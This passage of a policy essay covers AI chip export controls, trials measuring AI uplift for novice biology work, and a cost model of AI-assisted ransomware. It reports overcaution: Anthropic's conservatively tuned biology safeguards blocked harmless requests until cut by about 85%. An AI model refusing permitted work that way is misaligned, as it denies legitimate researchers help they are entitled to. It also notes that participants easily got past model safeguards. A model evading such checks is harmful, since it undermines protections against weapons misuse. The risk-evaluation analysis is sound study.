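The controls changed several times in the year to December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD to sell a similar chip there, in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reported. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for such sales with a case-by-case review. Exporters have to certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for chips and that sales of the product to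 China will not exceed half of its sales in the United States.

Other rules have become stricter. From 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centre is outside China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December Congress was also close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

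None of these decisions rested on a finding of foreign availability. When BIS announced the January rule, the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia probably couldn't have used the formal procedure, because it covers only national-security controls and BIS put the rule in its regulations on "regional stability". A separate provision on chips and chipmaking equipment mentions foreign goods, and it requires only that a foreign-made item "performs the same function". But an exporter who meets that test gets a case-by-case review, not the removal of the control. The four criteria are still useful for checking the argument.

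Chinese chips clearly meet the first criterion, since China makes them and companies use them. Z.ai has reportedly built an enormous data center with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Meituan, another Chinese company, says it trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. In 2025 a Huawei executive made the broader claim that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

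The source of the chips is less clearly foreign. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a teardown showing that Huawei's leading 2025 chip contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about 510,000 of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. These chips work as well as if all their parts were Chinese. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026, so about a third of that year's production is poor evidence of what Huawei can supply later.

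How far Chinese chips lag in quality depends on which American chip they are compared with. Epoch AI puts Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend on paper. The H200, which Nvidia may sell to China under licence, is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so the relevant gap for H200 licences is closer to twofold than sevenfold. Software widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

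A company can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and Huawei does this well. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But if a buyer needs two Huawei chips to replace one of Nvidia's, Huawei has to supply twice as many, so lower quality makes the quantity criterion harder to meet.

The substitution argument is weakest on quantity. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. That figure exaggerates China's shortfall, because Nvidia supplies the whole world. It is better to compare Huawei's output with Chinese demand. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei could not meet that demand.

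Licence applications give a rough idea of the size of the gap. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). If each chip counts as one H100, the approved chips would roughly equal Huawei's entire 2026 output, and the requests would be almost four times that output. Companies may have asked for more than they expected to sell. Even so, it is hard to call Huawei's supply sufficient when approved imports could double it.

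Satellite images of individual sites support the same conclusion. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its roofs to work out how much electricity its computers could use, then combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales. Their November 2026 estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 is growing quickly, and in late November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so even the top of the range for Horinger would be less than a tenth of that.

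A comparison of the largest sites is better evidence of who can train the biggest models than of either country's total computing power. It also suggests that the part of its site that Z.ai has switched on may be fairly small. A gigawatt would be more than three times the 286 megawatts that Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger's four main AI buildings, and they thought only two of the other large Chinese sites they examined closely were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

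The rule's military definition of "sufficient quantity" could still reverse the result. China's armed forces presumably need far fewer chips than all its technology companies together, and 880,000 H100-equivalents a year might cover their needs several times over. If the only goal is to stop China from running AI in weapons and command systems, there is therefore reason to doubt that chip controls achieve much. The case for keeping them is stronger for anyone who thinks military strength will depend on having the most capable AI models, because training those models takes very large amounts of computing power. The four criteria can't settle this disagreement because it is about the purpose of the controls.

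Nvidia's sales in China are poor evidence of how its chips compare with Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. If customers had been free to choose, such a fall would suggest that Huawei's chips were as good or much cheaper, but Washington limited what Nvidia could sell, and Beijing told Chinese companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

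Beijing's policy has also limited the effect of American licences. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China let in a limited number under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping this generation of chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). So even though Chinese chips were not an adequate substitute, an American ban on H200s would have blocked fewer chips than one would expect from the approvals, because Beijing was already blocking many of them.

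### Buying time

Supporters of an export control often concede that foreign substitutes are coming but argue that a delay is still worthwhile. The foreign-availability rule allows for this argument because it applies only when an item is already available abroad, not when a factory will start making it in three years. Even after a substitute arrives, the president can keep the control for up to 18 months.

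An export control can limit a country's computing power for years even if domestic production eventually replaces the imports. Suppose a country could import 100 units of computing power a year. Under an export control, it can get only what its own factories make, which is 40 units in the first year, then 55, 70, 85 and finally 100. An official who applied the test in the fifth year would find that the control made no difference, but the country would have gone without 150 units over the first four years.

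The delay could be several years for AI chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek finished training its next model late because it used Huawei chips. That is one company's experience, and the same article describes how Chinese developers have adapted by using their hardware more efficiently.

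The strongest objection is that a control may speed up the development of substitutes. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to help Huawei fix its software, which they would have little reason to put up with if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. If the country in the example responds by building a larger industry, and has 120 units a year instead of 100 from the sixth year on, it makes up the lost 150 units in seven and a half years. It is hard to tell whether this is happening, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry in any case. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, so any such effect has not yet closed the gap.

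The value of a delay also depends on how people use it and whom else it harms. The encryption controls probably kept messages readable to the NSA for several more years. But they also led American companies to build deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers. In 2015, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring it, researchers found that many websites still accepted this weak encryption, which put their visitors at risk.

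## AI chatbots and biological weapons

Researchers can test the effect of an AI chatbot more easily than the effect of the 1990s encryption controls, because they can withhold the chatbot from a control group. They have done this several times in biology, where the worry is that a chatbot could coach an amateur through work that used to take years of training. The volunteers answered questions, wrote plans or did laboratory tasks that only resemble parts of making a weapon, so estimating the risk from their scores takes some interpretation.

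### Why the control group gets the internet

In 2023 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might start a pandemic. They got enough relevant answers to worry the organisers. But the exercise, like the Nth Country Experiment, had no comparison group, such as students who spent the hour with a search engine, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots had added anything.

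Suppose 30% of people with a chatbot pass a test. If 28% pass with the internet alone, the chatbot has added almost nothing, but if only 3% do, it has raised the pass rate tenfold. A researcher who tests only people with chatbots can't tell which is true. Most trials therefore give the control group ordinary internet access and let the other group use AI models as well.

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study with such a control group. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those without. (A difference is significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, by convention less than one time in 20.) OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those with its GPT-4 model scored slightly higher than those without, but this difference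 wasn't significant either. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), sums up such studies as giving limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet.

Both studies had little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. OpenAI compared about 25 biologists who had the model with 25 who did not. By a standard calculation, a comparison that small has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the improvement would lift an average person above nearly 80% of the control group. RAND had only a few teams in each condition. The two studies were decent evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform people's planning, but they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

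### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was still unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into practical laboratory skills.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, the volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions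 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of a sequence modelled on making a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding. The researchers consulted it on the study's design, but it had no authority over the design.

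| Outcome | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all volunteers | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all tasks together | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main outcome, the group with AI had one fewer success than the control group. The interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is very wide. The models might have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

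AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, one of the core tasks. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all volunteers (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. Analyzing only the people who kept coming can mislead if AI affects who drops out, but the groups lost almost the same number of people, 12 and 13. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

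Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also measured how far each participant got. For 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. The 22 comparisons are far from independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so this result is less decisive than it sounds. The last row of the table gives an 85.5% chance of some benefit, estimated with a statistical model that pools all the tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered outcome, though it uses much more of the data. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary from Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

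### What the trial could have missed

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%. The trial had nine successes in total, so a large effect could have been missed by chance.

Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. They calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require between 600 and 700 volunteers, each using laboratory space for eight weeks.

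A null result should still change people's minds somewhat. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that the models doubled the odds of success or had no effect. If she hears only that the difference was "not significant", she should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to only about 40%, because the trial would probably have missed a doubling anyway. If she sees the counts, which show fewer successes in the AI group, she should lower it to about 30%. The AI group's better progress on intermediate steps should then raise her estimate slightly.

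The trial is more informative about very large effects. If the models of mid-2025 had made novices ten times as likely to complete the core tasks, about two thirds of the AI group would have finished them, which would have been obvious. The pooled estimate also makes an uplift above 2.6 times unlikely for a typical task.

The importance of any such number depends on the other steps needed to cause harm. The trial did not test whether people could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It also paid everyone to try, so it measured whether chatbots helped people succeed, not whether they led more people to try. Volunteers could not study in the evenings, ask other people for help or take longer than eight weeks, which probably made them less capable than a real attacker. But half of them came from biological fields and they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which made them more capable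 than a typical member of the public.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. It is plausible that risk would rise less than uplift, because laboratory skill is only one obstacle, and some outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who need no help. But these are guesses about an event with few precedents, and forecasters like these had overestimated the models' effect in this trial.

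### The same generation of models at a computer

A second study tested models from the same period and found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve in silico (on a computer), with up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight sets of test questions and exercises.

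The study combined two designs. Ten people without a science or engineering background worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI models, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, attempted long coding and problem-solving tasks. Most did one task, either with AI or without it.

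After a statistical adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The study's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the review repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI. That is still a big effect, and the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

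On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had both scores. The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. The comparison between novices with and without AI doesn't have that problem, but it rests heavily on ten people for the written questions. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting good answers from them.

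AI gave no benefit on one set of tasks, a long virology exercise on which the control group and the AI group had statistically similar scores of 58% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the exercise was based on, and they suspect this removed the advantage, because finding the right source was a large part of the work. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models may also have affected the scores. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the paper, much of a chatbot's uplift in written work is the kind that a good compilation of bomb-making facts would give, and it shrinks when the reader already has the right document.

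### Why the two trials disagree

In written work, a novice can hand in the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and that models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping. In one set of questions, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. In laboratory work, a novice can't hand in a model's description because the task requires the physical sample.

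The control group also has more chance to catch up over eight weeks. Suppose that by the end of a laboratory trial, 80% of the internet group and 90% of the AI group have worked out what to do, and that 8% of those people in each group have the practical skill to do it. The completion rates would be 6.4% and 7.2%. This hypothetical example shows how a model can help a lot with an afternoon's questions but make little difference to how many people finish a long project.

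Practical skill is also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what hands should do and what healthy cells look like. On a task that needed computer analysis before the bench work, the AI group submitted its requests sooner but got them right no more often, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have caught such errors, which a beginner may discover only after days of failed work.

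The volunteers may also have used the models badly. All of them had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use would not obviously have helped. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be partly true. Written tests may exaggerate what a model can do for an untrained person, and their trial may understate what a beginner with better training in AI could achieve.

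The computer-based study is the better guide for a developer who wants to know whether a model can supply missing knowledge. Hong and colleagues' trial comes much closer to measuring how many more amateurs could do the physical work, which a government may want to know.

### Users who are not beginners

Most of the public argument is about novices, because there are so many of them. But someone with a biology degree and a laboratory job starts much closer to success, so a smaller relative gain for that person could add more harm. In an invented example, a chatbot doubles the chance of success for 10,000 novices, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and raises it from 5% to 8% for 100 specialists. On average, this adds one success among the novices and three among the specialists.

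A null result for novices therefore can't show that a model is safe for specialists to use. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can judge a model's suggestions, reject the bad ones and ask sharper questions, and that trained researchers have already worked faster with AI. On the other hand, a specialist has less to learn, so the uplift could be small. When Anthropic asked over a dozen experts to test its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, several said independently that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this might be an illusion, since people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

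### The developers' own trials

Anthropic has also run its own uplift trials before releasing models. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of seven AI companies, listed one trial from Anthropic and none from the other six, apparently not counting OpenAI's 2024 study. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

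In its trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic found uplift that Zhang and colleagues call notable, but they criticise such trials as extremely small. In a group of eight, one unusually able volunteer can move the average a long way.

Participants in Anthropic's later trials were more skilled, but the trials were not much larger. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's tests, Anthropic described a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the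 six-person control group.

Nobody wrote a complete plan, so counting only successes would have shown no uplift. Anthropic's count of failures was a more sensitive measure, but comparisons between models are unreliable. In an earlier trial with slightly different conditions, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 failures, fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but more probably, differences between groups and conditions can change the average by a whole failure.

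After that, the human tests Anthropic published relied less on control groups. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports expert ratings and a team exercise with no internet-only group. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. In the exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists worked on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams with relevant specialists scored only slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, and graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be right, but no teams worked without the model, so it is hard to say how far apart the two groups would otherwise have been.

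The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another considered the task impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Taken literally, the model cut three weeks of work to two days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of the work may have gone into plans that would fail.

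People are also poor judges of what they could have done without a tool. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the volunteers without AI grew more confident over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those with AI grew less confident that it was helping. A control group would make it possible to measure the effect instead of relying on such impressions. Even a small one would be useful if the task is impossible without the model.

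| Models | Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RAND and OpenAI, written plans and questions | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Mid-2025 | Hong and colleagues, 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Mid-2025 | Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices at a computer | Internet only | Accuracy over 17%, against about 5% |
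| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Future of Life Institute's account of Anthropic's trial, 8–10 people per group | Internet only | Notable uplift in written plans |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, 12 biologists with the model | Internet only, 6 people | Significantly fewer critical failures, but no complete plan |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, expert ratings | Experts' judgement | Median of 2 out of 4 |
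| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Mowshowitz's quotations from Anthropic | Participants' and graders' judgement | Most called the task impossible without the model |

The results of the best-designed laboratory trial therefore apply to models that their developers have since replaced several times. Mythos 5.1, working alone, scored 58% on a version of the virology test where experts average about 22%. The uplift in written work has very likely grown since mid-2025. The uplift in laboratory work may have grown too, but written scores can't show by how much, because the mid-2025 models also outscored experts on written tests and made little difference in the laboratory.

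### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's policy in 2025 tied stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to a threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that when the company tested Claude Opus 4, it did not establish that the model had passed the threshold but could not rule it out. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

Anthropic's rule changes who has to produce the evidence. If a company adds safeguards only after proving uplift, a weak trial favours release, because a small study will usually find nothing significant. Under Anthropic's rule, the safeguards stay in place after a weak trial, so a company that wants to remove them has some reason to run better trials.

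Anthropic has kept to this approach. Its lower biology threshold now covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The September system card says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed this threshold, and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they had. The card's summary is less careful, saying only that the company judges Mythos 5.1 to have the capability, so someone who read only the summary could think Anthropic had established this rather than assumed it as a precaution.

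The higher threshold concerns new weapons with the potential for far greater harm. In April, a model met the definition if it could "significantly help" capable teams make such weapons, and Anthropic conceded that a very literal reading would already include many models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 called the judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models. By September, the definition required a model to substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model. Here too, Anthropic acted before it thought a model had reached the threshold, giving the general-access models extra safeguards for dual-use biology.

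The main argument for acting early is that wrongly leaving out filters could do far more harm than wrongly adding them. Suppose filters cost researchers and the company $50 million a year, and would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm if the uplift is real. They are then worth having if the chance of real uplift exceeds 5%. A null result from a trial like the one in Cambridge would not lower a reasonable person's estimate from 50% to anywhere near 5%. Judge Warren used a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, but filtering some of a chatbot's answers is a much milder restriction than an injunction against the press.

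Timing also favours it. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Anthropic released three versions of its most capable model between June and November 2026. A company that waited for a laboratory trial of each version would get the results after most users had switched to a newer one. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend thresholds with a margin of safety for such uncertainty. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds in time to prevent the harm to precise ones afterwards. Zhang and colleagues go further and want developers either to show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger protections.

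The precaution mostly burdens people with legitimate work to do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But most users never ask about biology, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of how often the safeguards stopped a biologist. Two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A cut that large suggests that most of the original blocks had not been worth the disruption they caused.

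The episode can also support the rule, since Anthropic was able to reverse the mistake within weeks. After the change, Fable 5 still would not help with dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. For the current models, organisations doing biomedical research can apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This helps an established institute more than it helps a student or a small laboratory that can't easily prove what it is.

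Critics can also doubt that the safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. If filters stop almost nobody, they have drawbacks and prevent little harm. However, only 11% of the participants used Opus 4, the one Claude model in the study that Anthropic had released with its stronger protections, so the figure mostly reflects safeguards weaker than those in dispute.

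A rule that applies whenever a company "cannot rule out" uplift may never stop applying, because small trials can't rule out a moderate effect and each new model is more capable than the last one tested. To avoid this, a company could announce in advance which result would lead it to remove a safeguard, such as a trial in which the top of the 95% interval for laboratory uplift was below 1.5. Such a trial would probably need well over a thousand volunteers, at least if as small a share of them completed the tasks as in 2025. The company could use fewer volunteers by choosing a task that more beginners can finish, but it would then learn less about the hardest parts of the work.

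## AI and cyberattacks

Biological attacks are so rare that forecasters have little data, but criminals attack computer systems every day. Police forces, government agencies and security firms publish figures on the victims and their losses. An analyst can use those figures to estimate how much harm people did without AI, then ask how AI changes each part of the estimate. Murray and colleagues did this in December 2025 for their nine cyberattack scenarios. Their results are rough, but they published enough of their numbers for a reader to see where the results might be wrong.

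### A ransomware gang in numbers

Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios from the 560 combinations that their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allowed. They preferred attacks that had been common in the past, and left out any in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. That is reasonable in a study of how AI helps criminals, but an average of the nine would probably exaggerate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole. Even so, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in only seven of the nine. The exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies.

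Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the scenario that Murray and colleagues describe most fully, a gang of about ten people rents it from a larger criminal group and attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through an unfixed software flaw, steals data, locks the files and threatens to publish what it stole.

To count such gangs, they started from an estimated 700 affiliates, the people and groups who rent ransomware. They estimated that about 200 of these would be gangs of the right size, and that 80 of those gangs would attack firms of this size. Of the 80, 32 would both steal and lock data, and about 10 of those would get in through software flaws. Each step relies on an assumption or on a percentage taken from a broader survey, so they put the plausible range at 1 to 40 gangs.

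Gangs don't publish their failures, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts in three ways. A gang of ten would have time for about 150 attacks a year. Dividing the known successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gives 350. A gang that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the estimate based on the gang's time. However, they later calculate a success rate below 10%. At that rate, the same known successes would imply about 550 attempts and nearly three times the harm they estimated.

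A successful attack takes nine uncertain steps, each estimated to have a 50% to 90% chance of working if the previous one worked. Multiplying these chances gives a 6.4% chance of completing all nine, so a gang with at least an even chance at every step would still fail about 15 times in 16. Because the chances multiply, raising each one by a twentieth of its value would raise the overall chance of success by 55%.

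A success costs the victim about $815,000 on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked this figure against the gangs' income. If all ransomware affiliates earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the estimated damage, so the check leaves most of the estimate untested. It also can't reveal errors that cancel out, such as too few attempts and too high a success rate.

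### Asking experts what AI changes

Crime statistics from before AI can't be used to measure how much AI adds, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to connect crime to AI's results on two tests. One test consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the other uses 40 real flaws that companies paid people to report. For each factor in the scenario, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They answered questions such as how likely a gang would be to get into a firm's network if it had full access to AI that could do everything up to a given task.

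Nine of the 43 specialists approached agreed to take part. Each made 50 judgements, one for every combination of ten factors and five tasks. For each judgement, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and finally answered alone again.

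One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same figure for every task, regardless of difficulty. There is no data on how a test score translates into crime, so nobody could check whether the experts' answers were right.

Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer of the baseline figures. They sent a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false values supported by false reasons. He objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the process works, at least for cybersecurity. The strength of this evidence depends on how he treated the nine genuine values, because a reviewer who objected to everything would also catch every fake. The test also covered only one person's knowledge of ordinary cybercrime, and someone can know that subject well but still be a poor judge of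 what AI will change.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of the estimates with AI by simulating five security specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates therefore implied that AI would add much more harm than the model's did, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. The experts may have been right, or they may have overestimated AI, as forecasters did before the laboratory trial with novices.

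### Combining the factors

The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The last column assumes an AI that can do every task in both tests. Murray and colleagues put the best scores in late 2025 at 55% on the puzzles and 12.5% on the real flaws. Models have improved a lot since then, so the last column may now be the better guide.

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that can do every test task |
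|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Damage per year | $102 million | about $258 million | about $590 million |

Each total with AI, like the baseline, is the product of unrounded factors. On these figures, the marginal risk from late-2025 AI was about $156 million a year in this one scenario. The higher success rate accounted for about three fifths of the relative increase.

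Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying the factors' most likely values this way is statistically unsound. They instead ran a simulation that drew 100,000 sets of values from the experts' ranges. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely total was $103 million, and 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion.

Murray and colleagues properly measure the increase by comparing the average with AI to the average without it. The most likely total with AI, $103 million, is close to the baseline of $102 million, but the most likely total is a poor guide to expected harm when a few possible outcomes are very bad. If a loss has a 90% chance of being $1 million and a 10% chance of being $20 million, the most likely loss is $1 million and the expected loss is $2.9 million. The width of the range is still a good reason not to rely on any single figure, including the $258 million in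 the table.

### A record year for software flaws

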